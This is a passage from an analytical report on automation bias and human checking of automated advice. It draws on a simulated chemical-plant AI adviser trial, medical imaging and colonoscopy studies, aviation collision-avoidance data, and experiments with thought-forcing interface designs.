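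*Managing the unexpected* also reports that the AI group had better "overall performance" in the first two scenarios. The grades are based on how quickly each person cleared the low-pressure alarm, so they don't show a separate benefit. The fastest quarter counted as optimal, the next quarter as good, and everyone else as poor, even those who saved the tank.

A similar problem affects scenario 3. Mietkiewicz and colleagues list a mean "response time" of 788 seconds without advice and 680 with it, and conclude that the advised group performed better overall. But according to the 2025 paper, the measure in this scenario is a survival time, which runs until the participant's last action before the temperature spikes, so a longer time is better. If the earlier figures use the same definition, the advised group kept the reactor stable for almost two minutes less on average, although the difference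 could be due to chance.

### Coloured alarms in the hardest scenario

The plain-alarm and paper groups both worked from paper, so comparing them shows the effect of colour-coding alarms by priority. Colour-coding made little difference in the tank scenarios, where few alarms sounded. In the alarm flood of scenario 3, the group with coloured alarms made significantly fewer errors (p = 0.034) and kept the reactor stable for longer (p = 0.002). Its outcomes were also better, but that difference narrowly missed significance.

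Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests on these two groups, so one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. The error result alone would be weak evidence, but the survival time result is stronger, and both point in the same direction. Participants with white alarms gave the display a median rating of 1 for how well it helped them tell important alarms from minor ones in scenario 3, compared with 5 in the paper group. Some participants with white alarms had followed the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm was critical.

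The statistical models also estimate how likely each group was to succeed in the two harder scenarios.

| Group | Scenario 2, Bayesian network | Scenario 2, regression | Scenario 3, Bayesian network | Scenario 3, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
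| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

The AI group did best in scenario 2 under both models, but the results for scenario 3 differ. The Bayesian network ranks the AI group below the other two groups with coloured alarms, while the regression ranks it first. The regression's ranking deserves less weight because it treats the group as a single number from 1 to 4, so it assumes that each added tool shifts the odds in the same direction in every scenario. The network can allow a tool to help in one scenario and hinder in another.

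The network's ranking is uncertain because the difference in errors between the screen and AI groups was not significant. Still, the results don't support the idea that AI advice is most useful when the situation is most confusing. In the alarm flood, the evidence is stronger for a colour code, which is much simpler to build.

### What the participants understood

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated their own understanding on a questionnaire, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the screen and AI groups. During the scenario, a researcher also asked three questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the AI group scored significantly lower.

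Self-ratings are a poor guide to awareness, because people who have missed something usually don't know that they missed it. The questions asked during the sessions therefore deserve more attention, but they did not compare the groups fairly. Most participants had to say which alarm needed attention first and why it had sounded. The AI group was instead asked what the adviser's message was about and whether it was clear. The AI group also got the first question sooner, after less time with the fault. The people who scored the answers also ran the sessions, so they must have known who had the adviser.

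The wording can't explain the whole difference. The last question, about what would change in the plant after the participant's action, was the same for everyone, and the AI group scored significantly lower on it too. Most plausibly, people who worked through a full procedure learned something about the fault along the way. Those given a short list of actions could fix the tank without learning why the actions worked, and would notice the gap only when the advice stopped or was wrong.

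Researchers on the project have described this result inconsistently. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analyse the same two groups in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They mention increased situational awareness in the abstract but warn in the introduction that the adviser could reduce it.

In their abstract, Mietkiewicz and colleagues claim that the adviser reduced workload, which also goes further than their data support. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ between the groups (p = 0.59), nor did mental demand, time pressure or effort. People with the adviser felt less frustrated. Their average heart rate was also lower, but the difference was borderline, and the comparison included only 31 people and did not account for variation in resting heart rates. Reducing frustration is useful, but it does not free the operator's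 attention for other work.

### How participants used the advice

*Lessons Learnt* reports that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures to the adviser, and that some turned to the adviser only when they had no time to read a procedure properly. Several did not notice a suggestion straight away. Others followed a suggestion but skipped essential steps and failed to solve the problem.

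The results for the AI group therefore show the effect of offering people advice, whether or not they followed it. If half of the group ignored the adviser, its effect on those who used it could have been about twice the average effect. A plant that installs such software would have the same mix of operators who use it and operators who ignore it, at least at first, so the average is still the more useful figure for a buyer.

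Some participants tried to follow the adviser and the written procedure together. The adviser's instructions were shorter and changed with the state of the plant, so the two could seem to conflict when they did not. Amazu and colleagues observed that participants who met an apparent conflict stopped using the adviser, and so wrongly rejected good recommendations. A written procedure is an independent check on the software only if the operator can tell a real disagreement from a difference in presentation.

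The alarm flood disrupted other tasks as well as the use of advice. In scenario 3 the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none managed to. Some never called the supervisor. Another participant pressed the emergency shutdown button when trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The designers had already changed the shutdown button's colour once, after someone made the same mistake in an earlier test.

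### How far the results carry over

The adviser worked in nearly ideal conditions. Its designers knew the three faults in advance and built the models around them. They considered a model of the whole plant infeasible, so they built a smaller one just for scenario 3. Two of the researchers, Mietkiewicz and Madsen, worked for Hugin Expert, whose software the team used to build and run the influence diagram. An adviser in a real plant would meet faults that nobody had modelled, and its diagnoses would be less reliable.

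Most of the participants had never worked in a control room. An experienced operator might recognise a failed nitrogen supply without help, which could reduce the adviser's advantage in speed, and might also have a better idea of when to doubt its advice.

The fixed order makes the scenarios hard to compare. Scenario 2 was a variation on scenario 1, so participants had just practised most of it. Scenario 3 came last, when they were tired, and differed from the others in equipment, the number of alarms and the need to phone someone. Nobody can tell which of these made the adviser less useful in scenario 3.

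Two hours is also too short for complacency to develop as it might over months of correct advice. None of the papers describes a group that was deliberately given wrong recommendations, so the experiment doesn't measure how often participants catch wrong advice.

### Advisers for nuclear operators

Nuclear engineers had tested similar tools before, with apparently larger benefits. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) built a system that helps operators find the right procedure for an abnormal event by comparing the plant's symptoms with a database and hiding irrelevant information. Thirty-two graduate students used it after training and a qualification test. Abbas and colleagues report that it reduced errors and decision time by 25% each, and that the students found the work less demanding.

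Hsieh's adviser produced a better result than the Turin adviser, but the tasks differed. Hsieh's students had to identify a procedure, which is what a symptom database does best. The Turin participants also had to carry out the response on a plant that kept changing, where an operator can choose the wrong valve even after the adviser has found the right procedure.

Kang and Lee (2022) tested a system for the first minutes of a nuclear emergency. It monitors the plant, identifies present and hidden risks, and shows the operator only the most relevant tasks. In scenario tests, it cut the number of tasks by 95%.

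Fewer tasks should save time, but the figure measures how much work the software takes over, not how often the operator does the rest correctly. If the system leaves out a task that matters, an operator who sees only five has little chance of noticing. Kang and Lee's system also follows fixed rules, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues criticise in both nuclear systems because such rules are hard to apply when the state of the plant is uncertain. They add that neither study measured situation awareness, so a loss like the one in Turin could have gone unnoticed.

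The licensed crews in the Halden simulator showed no such loss, but their procedure software also kept working. All of these trials therefore tested advisory systems that gave correct advice, or were at least intended to.

### A wrong diagnosis after a good record

AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, lets researchers test the opposite case. Participants keep the cabin's air within safe limits while doing other tasks. When something breaks, an automated aid diagnoses the fault, and participants can check the diagnosis against the system's readings before acting. The aid gives a series of correct diagnoses before it gives a wrong one.

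Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used this method in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Their first experiment compared manual work with three aids that took over increasing amounts of it, from diagnosis alone to carrying out the repair. The aids improved performance on the main and other tasks and reduced workload. People who had used the most automated aid had more trouble when they returned to manual work, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

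With all three aids, whatever their degree of automation, operators tended to check too little and accept a wrong diagnosis, so this tendency did not follow that pattern. Following the advice to limit software to diagnosis and leave the choice of action to the operator may keep operators in practice for when the software stops working, but on this evidence it doesn't protect them from a wrong diagnosis. An operator who believes that the control valve has failed will choose the repair for a failed valve, whether or not the software recommends it.

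The evidence is less firm than it sounds because a wrong diagnosis can surprise each participant only once, so each provides a single data point. If four of 20 participants accept an aid's wrong diagnosis, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94%. Experiments of that size could easily miss a real difference between two aids.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues looked at how experience with an aid changes people's behaviour. A failure of the aid had a stronger effect than a run of correct diagnoses. People who have seen the aid fail become more careful, which is reassuring where mistakes do little harm. In an irreversible process, an operator may start checking the aid only after a failure that has already destroyed a tank.

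The experiments also showed three ways people accept a wrong diagnosis. Some don't look at all the readings they need. Others see a reading that contradicts the aid but discount it. Still others look at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

Suppose the adviser in the formaldehyde plant kept blaming the control valve when the nitrogen supply had failed. One operator might never open the tank display. A second might see that the flow stays at zero with the valve wide open and decide that the flow meter is broken. A third might look at the zero and keep adjusting the valve. A log of which displays each operator opened would identify only the first operator.

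The Turin data hint at the same problem. The AI group did not open significantly fewer plant displays than the screen group in any scenario, yet it scored lower on the live questions. This count is a crude measure because it doesn't show how long anyone looked or at what. The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements, which could show whether people with the adviser looked at the readings but failed to take them in.

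## Error rates with automated advice in medicine and aviation

Each participant in the AutoCAMS experiments saw only one wrong diagnosis. Medical researchers can collect far more observations, because a radiologist can read dozens of scans in a session and the researchers already know the right answers. In aviation, researchers can compare advice with automatic action, which is rarely possible in industrial plants. When two aircraft come too close, the same software tells some pilots what to fly by hand, while in other aircraft the autopilot flies the manoeuvre.

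Only some of this evidence applies to industrial plants. A scan doesn't change while a doctor reads it, and doctors see disease far more often than operators see a runaway reaction. Collision-avoidance software only tracks nearby aircraft and recommends a vertical speed. Plant software has to tell many kinds of fault apart using sensors that may have failed, and the right response differs from fault to fault.

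### Three error rates

Three quantities are easy to confuse in these studies: how often people go wrong when the advice is right, how often they go wrong when it is wrong, and the net rate over all cases. In the symbols of the earlier cost comparison, *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, *v* the share of good advice that the person spoils, and *c* the catch rate. Then

net error rate = (1 − e)·v + e·(1 − c).

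If nobody checks the advice, the error rate is simply e. Adding a person therefore reduces the number of errors only if

e·c > (1 − e)·v.

When one recommendation in 200 is wrong, a reviewer must correct wrong recommendations at 199 times the rate at which they change correct ones to wrong ones, or they will add more errors than they remove. A reviewer who catches every wrong recommendation but spoils 1% of the correct ones makes more errors than the software would alone.

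That person may still be worth having. If a wrong action costs $2 million and a wrongly rejected recommendation costs $50,000, as in the reactor example, the person's catch rate has to be only about five times their spoiling rate, ignoring delay. Most studies count every error equally, so a finding that people made the results worse on average doesn't show whether they would protect a reactor. The net rate can also hide a poor catch rate. Skitka's students did better overall with an aid, even though they mostly followed its wrong instructions.

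### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on the net rate. It is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

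People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = +0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Both results can hold because the AI was often more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they stayed four points below the AI because they rejected more of its right answers than they corrected wrong ones. In the same experiment's bird-identification task, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. To reach 90%,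 people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers.

The same pattern appeared across the meta-analysis. The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If so, advisory software in a plant works best while it is less accurate than the operator, and the operator's check adds less as the software improves.

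The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, the combination did slightly better (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Approving a feed and choosing a diagnosis are both choices from fixed options. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as with most industrial AI advisers.

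Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone is a demanding standard, because a plant has to know in advance which is better. It is also slightly biased against the combination, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two noisy scores. The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI when they pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by an effect size of 0.35. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap widely, so the results don't show that the shortfall has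 grown.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the second analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The agreement with the earlier analysis makes a gross error less likely, but the finer results need more caution, including the finding that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

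### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how often 27 radiologists caught wrong advice. An average over many tasks can't show this. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious an image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the category, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

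The last column of the table combines the two measured rates in the proportions of those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the automated suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, and the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every one.

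The second column may understate how often radiologists caught the software's errors, because it doesn't count cases where they rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category. The first column shows that they also rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions, so they were willing to disagree with the software but poor at judging when to do so.

Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product. If one in 200 were wrong and the catch rates stayed the same, the rate of uncaught errors would differ by only 0.13 percentage points between the most and least experienced groups. A hospital or plant that monitored overall accuracy would not notice this difference, even though the catch rate of a plant's operators might determine whether a reactor is destroyed. People would probably also catch a smaller share of errors if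 errors were rarer.

Dratsch and colleagues compared how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, which doesn't show how they would have done with none. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, provides that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

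The inexperienced readers therefore did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. The very experienced readers, unlike the veterans in the mammogram study, seem to have resisted it completely, but 30 readings are too few to establish that. The tasks also differed, because an aneurysm reader can look again at the exact place the AI has marked, whereas a BI-RADS category summarises a whole image and gives no particular place to check. A plant adviser that names the instrument reading behind its conclusion is more like the aneurysm AI.

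### Physicians and a language model

A randomised trial in 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from plausible but wrong text. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, and a second group received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

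The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a single-blind trial that ran from June to August at several medical institutions in Pakistan. About 70% of each group consulted the model. If the advice affected only the physicians who read it, its effect on them was about 1.4 times the difference between the groups.

The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice even when they can choose whether to ask for it. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the net effect of offering the model is unknown. That effect would depend on how often the model makes such errors by itself, but the researchers set the error rate themselves. GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer models may be wrong less often, which would lower e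 but wouldn't address the trial's warning about c.

### Colonoscopy with AI

Colonoscopy is among the best-studied uses of AI in screening. A doctor draws a camera back through the bowel while software marks possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). This is a net rate because it includes examinations in which the software missed something.

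*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that randomised trials and meta-analyses have consistently found higher adenoma detection and fewer missed adenomas with AI support, particularly among very small growths. In one Italian trial at several centres, detection rose from 40% to 54%. The review also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may mean needless procedures and worry without preventing any cancer. Nobody has yet shown that finding more tiny adenomas reduces deaths.

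Another randomised trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, found no significant improvement in adenoma detection. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 43% of examinations without AI and 44% with it. For less experienced doctors the figures were 27% and 42%, but that group was too small for the difference to be significant. With AI, the experienced doctors found more sessile serrated lesions, a flatter kind of growth (27% compared with 11% without it).

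Taken with the radiology studies, these results suggest that inexperienced people gain most from correct advice and lose most from wrong advice. A supplier who tests an adviser only on correct recommendations will see the gains but miss the losses, which matters for the claim that AI can let new operators perform like veterans.

### Detection after the AI is gone

Help from software may also make people perform worse when they work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study in Poland that compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after clinics introduced it. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The obvious explanation is that doctors had grown used to the software's marks and searched less carefully without them.

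The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the clinics over the same period could have affected the rate. For example, the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the same question with a plan made in advance. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

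| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, so the researchers found no loss of skill and no lasting improvement.

The inexperienced group's rate was 4.4 points higher after AI than before it, at least partly because the doctors who had found the most polyps at the start did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to about 36%, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate how much the doctors learned.

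The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall of about five points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Trainees normally improve with practice, and this could have hidden some loss.

### Pilots and collision-avoidance advice

In aviation, investigators can measure how people respond to advice they are trained to follow immediately. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) monitors nearby aircraft. If one comes too close, TCAS first warns the crew and then, if necessary, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". The pilot should begin to respond within five seconds.

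In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings to check whether pilots followed TCAS advisories. Both work at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. Their data covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, and included 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The table shows how many pilots reached the vertical speed that the standard industry guidance requires.

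| Advisory | Correct after 8 seconds | Correct after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 21% |
| Descend | 25% | 31% |
| Level off, from a descent | 42% | 68% |
| Level off, from a climb | 44% | 58% |
| All types | 38% | 55% |

The guidance can count a correct response as a failure. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet a minute when the pilot receives a "climb" advisory. After five seconds to react and three seconds of the expected acceleration, the aircraft is climbing at about 450 feet a minute, but the guidance requires at least 1,200. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method, which requires only the vertical speed the aircraft could have reached by then. Under this method, measured compliance after eight seconds rises to 55%, and after 12 seconds it is 54%. IATA, the airlines' association, planned to adopt the second method for its own monitoring in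 2025.

Another 31% of pilots were moving in the right direction at eight seconds but too slowly, so about 86% in total had at least begun to follow the system's instruction. Whether a weak response counts as an error depends on how much separation the aircraft needed, just as half-closing a feed valve may or may not be enough to stop a runaway reaction.

Other definitions of compliance give very different figures. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time an advisory was active, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* reports that estimates of the share of advisories pilots ignored ranged from 1% to 35% before EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots in 2017.

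The high rate for "level off" may overstate how often pilots followed the advisory. Nearly two-thirds of the advisories were of this type, and TCAS typically issues them when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude. TCAS has no data on the planned level-off, so a pilot who ignored the advisory and levelled off as planned could count as having followed it. "Climb" and "descend" advisories are a better test, and correct responses to those never exceeded 33% under either method.

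The system can strengthen or reverse its first instruction when the situation changes and that instruction isn't working. Pilots responded too weakly or in the wrong direction to 18 of the 29 new instructions to climb or descend.

This evidence concerns v, the rate at which people spoil good advice. The radar data show how the aircraft moved but not why, and some pilots may have had good reasons to depart from the advisory, such as seeing the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the pilots' reasons, or estimate how often an advisory was wrong or how often pilots caught the error. They found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when pilots complied, although dangerous reductions in separation were too rare for firm conclusions.

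These are professional pilots following a short, spoken instruction that they have practised. An operator responding to an urgent recommendation from plant software will usually have had less practice and may have a more complicated action to carry out, so it would be optimistic to assume a better result.

### Autopilots that fly the advisory

On many Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the autopilot begins the manoeuvre within three to five seconds and adjusts the vertical speed to the one the advisory requires. All A350 and A380 aircraft have this function, and about a third of the A320 family and A330 fleets had it switched on in September 2021. The crew can disconnect the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand at any time, so the arrangement is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

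Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews left the autopilot on for 91% of advisories across more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. That shows crews accept the function, but it is weaker evidence that they are safer with it, because the figure comes from the manufacturer and doesn't include how accurately the autopilot flew or whether crews had good reason to disconnect it in the other 9%.

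Automatic flying removes most of v, the share of good advisories that pilots spoil, but it also lowers c, the share of wrong advisories that they catch, because the crew have only seconds to stop a wrong manoeuvre. The inequality gives a rough idea of when automatic flying is worthwhile. The thresholds below assume that the autopilot flies every advisory perfectly, that hand-flying pilots catch every wrong one, and that both kinds of error are equally serious. If pilots spoil 45% of good advisories, they do better than the autopilot only if more than 31% of advisories are wrong. If weak responses count as good enough, pilots spoil about 14%, and the threshold is 12%. Real pilots would miss some wrong advisories, which raises both thresholds. The case for letting the autopilot act is strong unless wrong advisories are common or much more dangerous than ignored ones.

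Simulations also support it. SESAR, a European air-traffic research programme, modelled encounters between aircraft, pilots' responses and errors in altitude readings. Its *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) concludes that automatic responses bring significant safety benefits if they begin within four seconds, whatever share of aircraft have the function. The upper end of the three-to-five-second range on current aircraft slightly exceeds that limit. Airbus also helped review and approve the report.

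The same simulations included a three-second delay to the first advisory, which is possible when an autopilot responds within two seconds. The delay made the advisories more acceptable to pilots and more compatible with air traffic control. It also gives aircraft that were about to level off time to do so, which should reduce needless alerts. Fast automatic action therefore reduces the need for the early, uncertain warnings that lead people to distrust a system.

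Automation can improve performance on average while worsening it in one kind of case. Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climb" advisories, which direct an aircraft to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A plant that tested automatic action only on its most common upsets could miss a similar problem.

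IFALPA (2014), the international federation of pilots' associations, set conditions for accepting automatic collision avoidance in a position paper. It asked for a warning before any automatic change of flight path and for the right to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre. It also asked for the function to be disabled below 1,500 feet, where needless activations are likely during take-off and landing. The Airbus design partly meets the request for a warning, because the autopilot visibly arms its collision-avoidance mode when the system first warns of traffic.

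### Acting at the last moment

Fighter aircraft can turn hard enough to make pilots black out, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Other pilots become disoriented or fixate on a target and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes are the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control and pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent.

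Popular Science describes two cases in which pilots passed out over a training range in Nevada. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft. No advisory, however accurate, could have saved them, because they had almost no chance of following it in time. Inagaki's argument for the computer in the take-off analysis also rests on what a person can't do in the time left.

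Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, requires the system that automatically pulls a jet out of a dive to activate only when it has to. Acting late makes that easier. If a diving jet is losing 700 feet a second and needs 2,500 feet to pull out, a pilot who takes three seconds to respond needs a warning by 4,600 feet. Fighter pilots may often dive through that height and pull out by themselves, so many of the warnings would be false. An automatic system can wait until just above 2,500 feet, where few pilots who are in control would still be diving.

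Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* credits it with saving three F-22s as well. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and claims that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

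The saves are persuasive because it is fairly clear that an unconscious pilot in a dive would have crashed. But they include only cases in which the system correctly intervened. Calculating its net effect would also require the number of needless pull-ups, any harm they caused, and the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

A reactor quench could work on the same principle. An operator who needs ten minutes to diagnose a runaway must get the warning while the evidence is still weak. An automatic quench can wait until the temperature leaves little doubt, if the coolant still has time to work. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the aircraft's computer can calculate the height it needs from its speed, its angle and a map of the ground, whereas a reactor's point of no return depends on what is in the vessel. At Cork, a quench timed for a batch with acetone could have come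 too late for the batch without it.

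## Design and training measures that keep the human check working

An automatic quench handles decisions that come too fast for a person. An operator has time to check before starting the DECC feed, because the vessel can be left cold in the meantime. This delay protects the plant only if the operator uses it to look for evidence that the advice is wrong. Designers and trainers can encourage this in several ways, some of which researchers have tested much better than others.

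### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest measure is to have the operator record a judgement before the software shows its recommendation. An operator who has already written "not ready, no acetone flow" has a reason to question a recommendation to start the feed.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this step and two others that force people to think. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the first design, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion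 and an explanation immediately. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Thought-forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The thought-forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The experiment supports making people stop and think, but the three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so it does not show that recording a judgement works better than a 30-second wait.

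Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the steps also led people to reject some good advice. When the AI was right, the averages imply that participants were right about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once and 67% if they had to think first. That gap could be due to chance, but even a small one matters when most advice is good. At the error rate and costs in the earlier reactor example, catching 16 percentage points more of the errors would save $1,600 per recommendation, but rejecting 5 points more of the good advice would cost about $2,500. If a wrong action costs $20 million instead of $2 million, the saving rises to $16,000 and easily justifies the step.

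The total delay depends on how often the software gives advice. A 30-second wait per recommendation adds 48 minutes a day if the system makes 96 recommendations, but only one minute if it makes two. Such a wait is unworkable in a runaway that leaves two minutes to act.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the more participants trusted and liked the design they were given, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. On average, though, participants didn't like or trust the thought-forcing designs significantly less, even though they found them more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), and they preferred them to having no AI.

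The steps helped some people more than others. Among those who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, whether or not they also found the best replacement. That similar improvement is encouraging for a plant, because an operator who suspects an error can hold the batch before knowing the right answer.

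The participants worked for about 15 minutes, so the results don't show whether such a step still works after a year. Writing "ready" twice a day could become as automatic as clicking "approve". A form that requires operators to enter the level in the acetone tank is harder to complete without checking it.

### Explanations and confidence figures

The participants who followed 64% of the wrong suggestions had been shown explanations, which are meant to help people see where the software's reasoning has gone wrong. Every group that received the advice also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or harmed. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and agree more with the AI whether it is right or wrong.

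These explanations may have been particularly unhelpful because of their content. The AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise the main ingredient on the plate, but its explanations compared the flavour and carbohydrates of possible replacements. That comparison could be accurate even when the AI had missed the main ingredient. The list of ingredients the AI had recognised was more useful, because participants could check it against the picture.

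Software at Cork could have made the same kind of mistake by correctly explaining the DECC dose but starting from the false assumption that the vessel contained acetone. A better display would show that assumption first, beside the flow reading that contradicts it, because an operator can check a stated assumption against the plant more easily than they can check a chain of reasoning.

One of the two ordinary designs also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low, and this made no significant difference. A confidence figure helps only if it is low when the advice is wrong. If the software flags low confidence on 60% of its errors and the operator checks only those cases, the operator can't catch more than 60% of the errors. The unflagged errors include those caused by a faulty sensor whose readings the software treats as accurate, and the high confidence figure gives the operator a reason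 to skip the check.

### Showing what the automation is doing

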